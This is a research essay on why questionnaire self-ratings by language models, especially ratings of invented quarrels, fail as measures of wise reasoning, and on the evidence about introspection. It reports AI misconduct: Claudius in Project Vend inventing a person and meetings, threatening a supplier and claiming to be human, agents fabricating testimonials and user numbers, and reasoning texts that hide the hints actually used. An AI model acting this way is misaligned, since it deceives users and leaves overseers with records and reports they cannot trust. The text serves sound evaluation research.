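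In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) put 376,350 questions from Reddit communities, which didn't concern the model itself, to three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They had a model check the answers for nine human-like cues, including personal history. The paper's text gives no separate rate for personal history. It reports that such cues had frequencies of 15 percent or less, and that differences within each model's use of them were concentrated in empathy, validation and emotion. Claims about a past were therefore probably rare, though 15 percent is only an upper limit on their rate.

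Two human annotators accepted every personal-history label in a sample of 150 answers. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because when a behaviour is rare, nearly all the labels mark it as absent. All 150 answers also came from Llama, the model that used personal-history language least.

Many of the Reddit questions were about personal matters such as relationships, health and careers, and a human commenter might well begin an answer with "the same thing happened to me". The models rarely seem to have done this. Unlike Chen's users, the people on Reddit were asking for information, not for an experience in return, and the system prompt told the models to answer the question directly.

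None of these studies measures how often the leading models of late 2026 invent a past, so researchers can't assume that newer models have stopped doing so, or that they do it as often as Chen's unnamed model did.

### Invented events at work

Models have also reported events that never happened without being asked for a personal story. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluator, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

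On March 31, 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. It then claimed to have signed the initial contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

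Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that had not taken place either. According to the notes, someone at the meeting told Claudius that it had been modified, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to normal.

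Claudius kept notes because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window. A later session could not have told from the notes alone that the meeting was fictional. Notes written by a model are therefore weak evidence that something happened, and an administrator looking for a model's conflicts in its records would need the original Slack messages.

The shop also gives reason to doubt Chen's claim that any past a model describes in the first person is fabricated "by construction". The claim is plainly right about pets, a childhood or a breakup, but Claudius had real disagreements. An employee questioned why it offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point, announced a plan to drop discount codes and was offering them again within days. If it had later described this dispute from an accurate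 record, its first-person account of the past would have been true.

The same applies to a model that mentions a disagreement from earlier in a conversation, or states that it was trained on text. Chen's argument works for human biographies, which was enough for that study. It can't be used to sort replies to the SWIS, because it would count a real disagreement with a user as an invention. In a chat with no memory and no earlier messages, however, it is nearly right, since the model has no quarrel with a friend to draw on.

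AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes less dramatic inventions. Several AI agents were promoting their projects by email. Claude Opus wrote that many teachers were already using one of the projects in class, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 added made-up testimonials and user numbers. In its reasoning before the numbers, Sonnet wrote only that such figures would demonstrate relevance, with no sign that it had looked for real ones and failed to find them. GPT-5 sent fewer emails but showed much the same pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails.

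Promotional emails normally include testimonials, and these agents invented some to fit the format. This suggests that a model may invent a conflict simply because a wisdom questionnaire asks for one, though the comparison is loose because the agents were also trying to promote something.

### Why models invent pasts

The content of invented pasts almost certainly comes from human-written training text. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which come from different companies, described nearly the same afternoon with the sprinklers, probably because people often include such scenes when they write about childhood. In 2026 Anthropic proposed that language models are best understood as actors or authors who can simulate characters. On this view, a model asked about a recent quarrel writes what a suitable character would say, and most characters in human writing have friends and quarrels.

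This does not explain why one model tells a story and another declines, since both learned from such text. The evidence that this text makes models claim the stories as their own is indirect, because none of the studies described here varied the training data to see whether models then invented pasts less often.

Reciprocity in conversation could explain some of the variation. People who hear about a friend's divorce often mention one of their own, and models are trained on many such exchanges. Chen's rates of nearly zero and about 40 percent fit this explanation well. But the two sets of dialogues differed in more than the invitation, so a cleaner test would keep the user's story the same and remove only the request for one in return. In AnthroBench, human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, but that result combines all the behaviours. SWIS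 respondents don't hear another person's story first, so reciprocity may matter less for the questionnaire than for a chat.

The evidence is strongest for the prompt's influence on whether a model claims a human past. Diep (2025) describes how a model given the role of a neurosurgeon and asked how it acquired its knowledge recounts medical school, surgical residencies and board certifications in convincing detail. Chen's no-past instruction had the opposite effect. Ibrahim and colleagues prepared two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for an experiment with 1,101 people. One prompt said that the model had personal relationships and history, and the other said that it had neither. The first version showed far more human-like behaviour in every category, including claims of personhood. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the prompt must have caused the difference.

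Those prompts contained explicit statements about what the model was. The SWIS instruction to "think of a recent disagreement with a friend" contains only the implicit assumption that there was one. Researchers could test the effect of that assumption fairly easily by giving the same model two versions of the question, one with the usual wording and one that first asks whether it has ever had a disagreement with a friend. If invented episodes were much rarer with the second version, the scale's usual instructions would be causing many of them.

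The same explanation fits the shopkeeper, Claudius, less well. According to Willison, its system prompt in *Project Vend* began "You are the owner of a vending machine", and an owner might well have signed a contract in person, but Claudius had the same role for weeks without claiming to wear a blazer. Anthropic says it does not understand what set off the episode. It mentions that parts of the set-up were deceptive, such as telling Claudius it was using email when it was using Slack, and that models can behave unpredictably over very long tasks.

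Post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, could make a model either more or less likely to supply a conflict of its own. Ibrahim and colleagues think companies use it to discourage talk of family and childhood while encouraging friendliness, which would explain why their four models had such similar profiles. Llama 3's disclaimer fits that account. But assistants also learn to give people what they ask for. Anthropic suspects that this made Claudius too quick to grant discounts, and it could also lead a model to supply a conflict when asked for one.

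This cause has the weakest evidence. The suggestion that companies discourage talk of childhood is a guess from the results, and Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 differ in far more than their post-training. A convincing test would give the recall instruction to the same model before and after post-training. Companies also change this training between versions, so a disclaimer from a 2024 model is a poor guide to what its successors will answer.

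## What a rating of an invented conflict can and cannot show

Suppose a model answers the SWIS with the quarrel over the cancelled hike, and its ratings average 4.6. Lowering this average to allow for self-flattery, as one would with a person's, assumes that the ratings deviate from a true value, and it is hard to say what that value would be for an invented quarrel.

### Nothing for the ratings to match

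The argument has four steps:

1. Each SWIS statement concerns what the respondent did or thought while one particular conflict was unfolding.
2. A rating is accurate to the extent that it matches what the respondent did or thought then.
3. The conflict with Daniel never took place.
4. The ratings therefore have nothing to match, and they cannot be accurate reports of how the model reasoned in a conflict.

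Whether one calls the model's ratings false or empty, they don't measure its reasoning in a conflict. One could argue that they are false because the model put itself in nobody's shoes, so the correct rating for that statement is 1, "not at all", as it is for the other 20. The model's true score would then be 1.0. That score would suggest a remarkably closed mind in a person who had really quarrelled, but not in a respondent that had no quarrel. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the display showed 0, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead.

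A better reply is that the ratings can be accurate about the story. In the story, the narrator did try to see Daniel's side, much as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, so a rating of 5 fits. That seems right, but the ratings then describe a character in a short text, and anyone with the text can check them. A tester could give a second copy of the model the story without the ratings and ask it to rate the 21 statements for the narrator. If the two sets of ratings agree closely, the first model's self-ratings add little information beyond the story. A stranger who rated Marta from her account of her argument with Ines would match her own ratings much less closely, because Marta may have doubted herself without writing it down.

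Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adopts the principle that a measure is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. Marta's reasoning in the argument left a memory that influences her ratings. The model's training, the prompt and the story it has just written caused its score of 4.6. A general tendency to reason wisely could be among these causes, which is the best hope of giving the score some meaning, but knowledge of what wise people do would produce the same score.

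### One author for the quarrel and the conduct

People also choose which conflict to report, which already makes their scores hard to compare. But Marta could choose only from quarrels she had been in, and she couldn't change how she had behaved in them. The model invents both the quarrel and the narrator's behavior. It can write about a minor conflict, such as Daniel canceling a hike, and make the narrator patient. It could as easily write about a dispute over an inheritance and a narrator who shouted.

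Evidence about what models tend to choose comes from studies of older models. According to *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, stories by models are "homogeneously positive and lack tension", while human stories are more suspenseful and more varied in structure. Cornell, Jin and Zhang (2024), in *The Role of Episodic Memory in Storytelling*, gave GPT-3.5 summaries of 2,572 events that people had experienced and asked for a first-person story about each. The model used more positive words than both the people who had lived through the events and other people who had imagined them from the same summaries. When the researchers asked for an "event" instead of an "imagined story", which is closer to what the SWIS does, the wording became even more positive. Giving the model forty human stories as examples also made its wording more positive, although those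 stories were less positive than the model's own.

A model that favors cheerful words, as GPT-3.5 did, would probably write quarrels that are easy to handle well. But cheerful words are not the same as wise conduct, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so newer models may differ.

Having one author also makes the 21 ratings agree with each other. Lin warns that very high agreement between questionnaire items can mean that a model "generates a coherent narrative" instead of answering each item independently. On the SWIS, this is to be expected, since the model has just written a narrative and the ratings follow from it. A considerate narrator will take Daniel's view into account, look for a compromise and wonder whether he himself is wrong.

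The story doesn't have to be very coherent for this to happen. If the 21 statements correlate with one another at *r* on average across repeated runs, the standardized form of Cronbach's alpha is

alpha = 21*r* / (1 + 20*r*)

An average correlation of one third gives an alpha of .91, about the level human respondents reached. Alpha would rise further if the narrator were kind in some runs and unkind in others, because all the ratings would then go up or down together.

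Marta's ratings were less even, at 4.0 for seeking a compromise and 1.5 for taking an outsider's viewpoint. A model that gives itself at least 4.5 on every facet should arouse suspicion, but an uneven profile would not show that it remembered anything. The model could have drawn on the many characters in its training text who are good at one thing and bad at another.

### A worked example

All the scores in this example are made up. A tester gives one model the SWIS 20 times under each of four instructions, starting a new session each time.

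| Instruction | Invented mean score |
|---|---|
| Think of a recent disagreement with a friend | 4.6 |
| Think of a recent disagreement with a friend that you handled badly | 1.9 |
| Think of a recent disagreement with a friend about something minor | 4.7 |
| Think of a recent disagreement with a friend that put the friendship at risk | 3.9 |

The words "that you handled badly" lower the score by 2.7 points. This shows that the model can interpret the statements well enough to give a narrator lower ratings. It also shows that 4.6 is not the model's level of wise reasoning, because the model was the same in the first two rows.

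A person's score would presumably fall too, so the drop alone does not prove invention. But the extra words lead a person to recall a different event, in which their behavior has already happened. The model makes up the narrator's behavior partly in response to those words, and no past conduct limits how low or high the score can go.

The last two rows differ by 0.8, so the seriousness of the quarrel affects the conduct that the model writes. The tester now reads the 20 stories from the first row and finds that 17 are about minor matters and 3 about serious ones. With that mixture one would expect a mean of

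(17 × 4.7 + 3 × 3.9) / 20 = 4.58

which is almost exactly the 4.6 that the model got. Its preference for minor quarrels explains why it scored 4.6 and not 3.9. If the tester compared two models using only the first instruction, the one that scored higher might simply be the one that wrote about smaller problems.

In the human data, the same respondent scored higher for the more serious of two conflicts, the reverse of the made-up pattern here. If a real model showed the human pattern, that would not be evidence of memory either, because the model could have learned from text that people take more care when a friendship is at stake.

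### Checks a tester can run

These checks are most useful when a product has some memory and it is unclear what information the model could use. Even in a new chat, they show what the ratings depend on.

Lin recommends giving the whole questionnaire repeatedly in independent sessions. Researchers should use the programming interface, because a chat website may add memories or custom instructions. They can continue until the 95 percent confidence interval extends, say, no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4, this takes about 16 runs, since (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.2)² is 15.4. With a standard deviation of 0.9, it takes about 78.

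The tester should compare the stories as well as the scores. Someone who answers twice in one afternoon will normally describe the same recent quarrel, whereas a model may describe a quarrel with Daniel in one session and with Maya in the next. Even if Daniel appears repeatedly, this is not evidence of memory, because stories by the same model tend to resemble each other. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used automated methods to judge which stories were most alike. For almost all of the ten models, these methods matched a story with another by the same model at a normalized rate of between 80 and 90 percent. The rate for human writers was 30.8 percent.

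The tester can ask about a detail the story left out, such as how Daniel broke the news, and can put the same question to the model in 20 copies of the conversation. If the model answers that Daniel sent a text message in some copies and phoned in others, no stored event determined the answer. Agreement across the copies is weaker evidence of a stored event, because a text message may just be the most likely answer. The tester can also count how often the model says it has forgotten something, as human respondents may.

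Marta could rate her conduct before describing the argument, though perhaps less accurately, because the argument had already happened. A model that gives its ratings first has no story yet to base them on. The tester can then edit the transcript so that the model appears to have rated itself 2 throughout, and ask what the argument was about. If the model describes an argument in which it was stubborn, it is fitting the story to the ratings.

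If the tester supplies the conflict, the model cannot choose an easy one. The tester can also specify how the model behaved, for example by stating that it interrupted its friend and never asked for his reasons. The model should then rate itself low on perspective-taking. If it rates itself high, the tester can repeat the description with a stranger called Anna in the model's place. A 2 for Anna and a 4 for the model would point to self-flattery, while a 4 for both would suggest that the model is ignoring the description or agreeing with everything.

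Brienza and colleagues mixed seven extra statements into their scale that seemed plausible in a conflict but had no theoretical connection with wisdom. In people's answers, these statements either grouped together or spread over several factors. If a model gives them 5s as well, its high score probably comes largely from a tendency to agree with statements in general. Lin cites work in which models showed this tendency, endorsing both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Sühr and colleagues note that a model that gives the same answer throughout can score near the midpoint of a questionnaire with statements worded in both directions. The SWIS has no reversed statements to offset such a habit.

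### Could the portrayal predict behaviour?

An invented quarrel might still be informative. If a model could portray itself as either patient or sulky, and it writes itself as patient in 95 quarrels out of 100, we may learn something about the model from that pattern. Psychologists have long used made-up stories in a similar way. In the Thematic Apperception Test, people invent stories about ambiguous pictures, and the tester looks for themes that may reveal something about the storyteller, although psychologists dispute how well this works.

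There is a more specific reason to expect a link in language models. Anthropic has proposed that an assistant is a character that the model portrays. If so, the same character may appear in the story about Daniel and in an argument with a user over a contract summary. Training that made the character considerate in one situation could have done so in the other too.

This idea treats the story as a sample of the model's writing, so it doesn't matter that the event never happened. Whether the sample predicts anything has to be tested, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, in which models' rankings on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour on related tasks. This evidence is indirect, because the questionnaires were different. Claudius also soon went back to offering discount codes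 after saying it would stop, which suggests that what a model writes may not predict what it does.

To establish a link, researchers would need to score many models on invented conflicts and separately measure how the same models behave when a user actually disagrees with them. The people rating that behaviour should not know the models' scores on the invented conflicts. If the true correlation were .5, the study would need about 29 models for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it, with slightly different versions of one model counted as one. The researchers would also have to choose an instruction beforehand. Otherwise they could try all four from the worked example and report whichever predicted best.

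To test whether it matters that the model is writing about itself, researchers could also have each model write quarrels for a fictional person, Anna, and rate the same statements for her. If Anna's scores predicted the model's behaviour equally well, the model's portrayal of its own conduct would not improve the prediction beyond what its general writing habits allow. A stronger test would be to train a model to portray itself differently and see whether its behaviour towards users also changed.

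Sühr and colleagues, following the psychologist Paul Meehl, want claims about the traits of models to face tests they could easily fail. This is such a test, because the correlation might well be zero. If the correlation were substantial, researchers would have a new measure of the conduct a model portrays in invented conflicts. They still couldn't compare the 4.6 with Marta's 2.8 without measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same level of the attribute would answer the statements in the same way.

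### People reconstruct their memories too

One might object that this standard is too high, because people also partly make up their past. In *The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995), 24 people read accounts of events from their childhood. Relatives had supplied the true accounts, but one account, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was false. In later interviews, six of the 24 still said they remembered the false event fully or in part.

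People also revise their memories of their past selves. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) studied students who had taken a study-skills course. The course did not improve their grades, but afterwards they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made it look as if they had improved. A SWIS respondent who has since made up with a friend might similarly revise the memory of their quarrel.

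In *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared memory and imagination on a larger scale, with 6,854 short stories. Some participants wrote about something memorable that had happened to them and summarized it. Three to six months later, some of them retold the story from their summary. Others received a summary of someone else's experience and imagined the story behind it.

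The researchers measured sequentiality, which is how much better a language model, GPT-3, predicts each sentence of a story when it has the earlier sentences as well as a summary, rather than the summary alone. Imagined stories had higher sequentiality than recalled ones, and retold stories fell in between. The researchers concluded that people who imagine an event rely more on general knowledge of how such events go, and that memories also come to rely on it more over time. This would support the objection well, since Marta's account would become more like a model's as the months passed.

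Later work has considerably weakened the finding. *From Stories to Statistics* (Sunny, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it with newer models on 2,395 pairs of stories and examined the two parts of the measure separately. The figures below are for Llama 3.1, and lower numbers mean more predictable sentences.

| | Imagined | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability given the summary | 3.39 | 3.12 |
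| Unpredictability given the summary and earlier sentences | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Sequentiality (the difference, before rounding) | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The second row is nearly the same for both kinds of story, so almost all of the effect comes from the first. Recalled stories fitted the summaries better, which is unsurprising, because the people who recalled the events had written the summaries. When Sunny and colleagues had a model write the summary from one of the two stories, chosen at random, the effect size (Cohen's *d*) fell from 0.57 to 0.13. When the summary always came from the imagined story, there was a slight effect in the opposite direction. Piper, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Fiction Flows*, also reproduced the original contrast but found that it shrank substantially under other versions of the formula. They found a more robust difference between published fiction and non-fiction,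 but those texts are very different from questionnaire answers.

The apparent drift of retold memories may have the same cause, since people wrote their summaries for the first telling. Cornell and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's stories had higher sequentiality than recalled ones, but they used the same summaries, so that result is doubtful too. Their finding about positive words doesn't depend on sequentiality.

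Sap and colleagues also found that recalled stories contained more concrete words than imagined ones, and more words about time and space. The difference remained when people retold their stories several months later. In one recalled story, the writer sprayed a hummingbird with a garden hose and mentioned feeling low because friends were too busy to meet. The imagined version had squirrels, a few deer and one tiny hummingbird. These differences are averages, so a tester can't use them to decide whether a single story is true. A model can also add concrete details, such as a weekday or a garden hose, if someone asks for them.

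The comparison with human memory is therefore partly right. Marta may have filled gaps in her memory with what usually happens in arguments about money, and some of her ratings may be guesses about what she was thinking. If Ines had never borrowed any money and someone had planted the memory, there would be no real event for Marta's ratings to match either. The argument about the missing event applies to any person or model that rates an event that never happened.

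For most people, though, the event did happen. *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the reliability of episodic memory to its grounding in a particular time and place. Even when this grounding is poor, the memory is of a real event and can be wrong about what happened. A researcher could correct Marta's account by asking Ines what she remembers or reading the messages they exchanged. There is no one to ask about Daniel, and a second version of that story would be no more correct than the first.

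The evidence for the SWIS also already reflects ordinary memory errors. Respondents in the validation studies misremembered things, yet their scores were only weakly related to self-deception and had some relation to their goals and choices. The relations to goals and choices might have been stronger if their memories had been better. This evidence supports using the scale with other people whose memories are about as imperfect, but not with a respondent that was never in the conflict.

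## How reliable models are when they report on their own reasoning

Suppose a model really has had a disagreement with a user. It summarized a rental contract, the user complained that the summary was unfair to tenants, and the model defended the summary before revising it. The user then pastes in the SWIS, and the model gives itself a 4 for "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective". The disagreement really happened, but that isn't enough to make the rating a good report.

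| What goes wrong | Example | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The event never happened | The quarrel with Daniel | Look for the event in the record |
| The report does not draw on the process behind the reply | The model gives itself a 4 because the exchange sounds polite | Change the process, keep the text the same, and see whether the rating changes |
| The report does not match conduct | The model rates itself as open but dismissed the tenant's point | Compare the rating with what the model did, then or later |

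A model's report on itself can match its behaviour without being based on the process that produced that behaviour. A stranger who read the exchange about the contract, for example, might rate the model's behaviour quite accurately while knowing nothing about how it generated its replies.

### What would count as introspection

Introspection is a report about an inner state or process that depends causally on that state or process. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for it. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different inner state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that rereads its reply and concludes that it was considerate is not introspecting. The model must also register the state as its own before putting it into words. If someone stimulates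 a model to say "love", it may start a sentence with "I am thinking about" and end it with "love" without having recognized anything about itself.

The hardest requirement to meet with the SWIS is that the model's report draw on its internal processes, because a disagreement leaves so much text that the model could reread instead.

### Evidence that models have some access

*Looking Inward* (2024) was an early test comparing how well a model can predict its own behaviour with how well another model can predict it. Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models, for example, whether their answer to a certain prompt would be an odd or an even number. At first the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent after further training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

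The researchers also trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Llama 70B. Llama was still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model and had seen the same kind of examples. Llama therefore seems to have used information about itself that the examples didn't contain. It may have computed its answer internally and then checked whether that answer was odd or even. But the models did poorly at predicting longer outputs such as stories, and an account of a disagreement is more like a story than a number.

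Lindsey instead changed a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text. He recorded the activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations while it processed something else. In the prompt, he explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" this way and asked whether the model noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, and that the thought had to do with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed it.

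Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time when the injection was in the best place and at the best strength. This shows that an inner state can influence a report, but a questionnaire needs respondents who succeed far more often. Lindsey also warns that the other details in such an answer, such as the thought feeling overly intense, may be made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the SWIS because it concerns something the model appears to have done already. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. So its account of an earlier turn depended partly on its activations before that turn. This is probably the best evidence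 that a model can draw on an earlier state when it explains itself, although the explanation was of a single word and Lindsey had planted the intention.

Later work has looked for the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a causal path in which an injected concept suppresses parts of the network that otherwise promote the answer "No". The path is absent before post-training and seems to come from a stage that trains the model to prefer some answers over others. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also describes internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and which position it names. These results make it less likely that the models were just guessing or agreeing with the researcher.

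A model may also detect an injection and deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found clear internal signs that it detected injections, though it usually reported nothing. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent. A model's statement that it can't observe its own processing is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

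### Evidence that the access is shallow

Binder and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways, so a model might predict itself better simply because no other model resembles it closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by including nearly identical models, such as two versions of one model that started training from different random numbers. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical, and separately measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a nearly identical model.

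Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such advantage. The models mostly judged the sentences correctly, so they had understood the question, but their answers weren't particularly informative about their own probabilities. Unlike Binder and colleagues, the researchers didn't train the models in self-prediction, which may explain some of the difference. A SWIS respondent wouldn't normally have had such training either.

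Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raised a different doubt about the injection experiments. If every trial is either normal or contains an injection, a model can succeed by detecting that something is odd, without identifying a change to its activations. They added trials that left the activations alone but used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had detected injections about as Claude did, often reported an injection on these trials too. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't distinguish odd prompts from injections.

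This shows that the original test can't rule out that Claude makes the same mistake. The researchers couldn't test whether it does, because they had no access to the version Lindsey used.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a task in which models learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. The texts described everyday actions, some of them unethical. The team redefined the labels so that they still depended on the activations but no longer on whether the action was ethical. The models' accuracy then dropped almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. They had apparently been judging the ethics of the texts rather than reading their own activations.

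In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues reported in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a language model could often tell where its activations had been changed, but they also reported a reason to discount this success, which is that it depended heavily on the layer changed. They had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, changed its activations at one of them, and asked which one. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. At the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time when the change was in the first layer, but only 37.7 percent when it was a few layers later.

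The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. It reached 98.3 percent accuracy at an early stage of training, when the model's own answers were still no better than chance. Even on an untrained network with random weights, it reached 37.2 percent. The altered sentence leaves a trace that is very easy to detect, so a model could report it without being able to inspect its processing more generally. It is unknown whether the model uses the same trace as the classifier.

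Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call one form of this problem causal bypass, in which a report relies on a signal that usually accompanies the state being reported but has no causal connection with it. If the model in the contract dispute treats its own polite wording as a sign that it considered the tenant's view, its rating will often be right without coming from introspection. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by changing individual signals during training, so that a model had to track the signal itself to give correct reports. They studied simple signals such as the activity of one artificial neuron.

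*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. That seems fair, but the disagreement is limited, because researchers on both sides accept that some changes inside a model can affect what it reports. None of the experiments above tested whether a model can report something like having considered another person's view. Nobody planted that kind of process in the model, and it probably involves many parts of the network over many words.

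### Asking for a number

The SWIS uses ratings, and Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what such ratings track in *Don't Ask*. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models. After each reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They also built a probe for each state, which measures, for example, how much the model's activations resemble those for happy replies rather than sad ones.

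The probe reading from the reply before the question was only weakly related to the rating. Even where a model showed a clear positive link, that reading explained only 2.0 percent of the variance in the rating on average. The reading after the question explained 13.6 percent. Asking the question moved the reading by about three standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. The rating therefore mostly reflected a state that the question had altered.

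The ratings had some causal link to the probed states, because pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the matching rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But they weren't specific, since a rating was linked more closely to its own probe than to each of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A model's ratings of itself were also related almost as closely to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant".

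When a model takes the SWIS, the state of interest is the one it was in during the dispute, before the whole event reconstruction and not just before one question. Each reconstruction question could move the model further from that state. However, the models in this study were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first.

### Stated reasoning and the wording of the prompt

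Instead of relying on a rating, a researcher could look for a sentence about the tenant's point of view in the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, but that text can leave out what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts in which the correct answer to every example was listed first. The models followed the pattern, but their explanations gave other reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports similar results for later reasoning models. When researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt, the models used them but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

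In the contract dispute, the model may have revised its summary because the user sounded annoyed. If so, and its reasoning text mentions only fairness to tenants, a reader would wrongly credit the model with taking another perspective. The written reasoning can still affect the answer, and what it mentions may be correct, but a reader can't tell from it whether something else also mattered.

Models' reports also change with the prompt. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, asked seven models what subjective experience, if any, was present. They ran 50 trials with each of four lead-ins, and another model judged whether each answer claimed an experience.

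| What came before the question | Claims of experience, six models | Claims of experience, Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep focusing on the act of focusing | 66–100% | 100% |
| Instruction to write about the Roman Empire | 0% | 82% |
| Instruction to generate ideas about consciousness | 0–2% | 22% |
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |

None of the experiments included an independent measure of experience, so they can't show whether the focusing instruction changed the models' inner state or only how they talked. One could still argue that the state changed and that the models' answers reported the change. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, suppressing internal features associated with deception and role-play made claims of experience more common, which would be unexpected if the claims were ordinary role-play. Claude 4 Opus claimed an experience every time when given no lead-in,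 but only 22 percent of the time after an instruction about consciousness. The researchers suspect that mentioning consciousness triggers a disclaimer the model learned in training.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt made reports more accurate. They could tell because they had planted the concept themselves. Nobody plants a known amount of perspective-taking in a model before giving it the SWIS, so if a friendlier introduction raised the model's rating from 3 to 4, researchers could not tell which number was closer to the truth.

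### Whether self-ratings match behaviour

A model's self-rating could be useful without any introspection if it predicted the model's behavior. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-regulation, followed by tasks that measure risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with the user). Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

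In people too, broad traits predict specific acts only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Much of the same team therefore asked 11 models more specific questions about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). The table shows how these answers correlated with behaviour.

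| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Without the implicit-bias task, the average correlation within one conversation was .40, not far below the figure of about .47 that researchers find between people's intentions and their behaviour. The personality questionnaire still predicted nothing. This supports the SWIS's premise that questions about something specific work better than global ones.

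For most of the models, the link between self-descriptions and behaviour disappeared when the questions and the task came in separate conversations. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link overall. For sycophancy, the models' self-descriptions stayed fairly similar from one conversation to the next (.59), but their behaviour did not (−.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had influenced the behaviour when both came in the same conversation, because models tend to adopt a policy they are asked to evaluate.

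Sycophancy is the task most like a dispute with a user, so its collapse is the most worrying for the SWIS. But in the contract dispute, unlike in that task, the behaviour comes before the questionnaire, so the questionnaire cannot have influenced it. A good match between the model's answers and its behaviour would then have a different ordinary explanation, that the model can read what it did.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the replies the models are likely to write to users. They measured the probability of various replies to real requests for advice or opinions. Earlier research had linked each reply to certain values or personality traits. The researchers then ranked each model's values and traits twice, once from its questionnaire answers and once from the probabilities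 of its replies.

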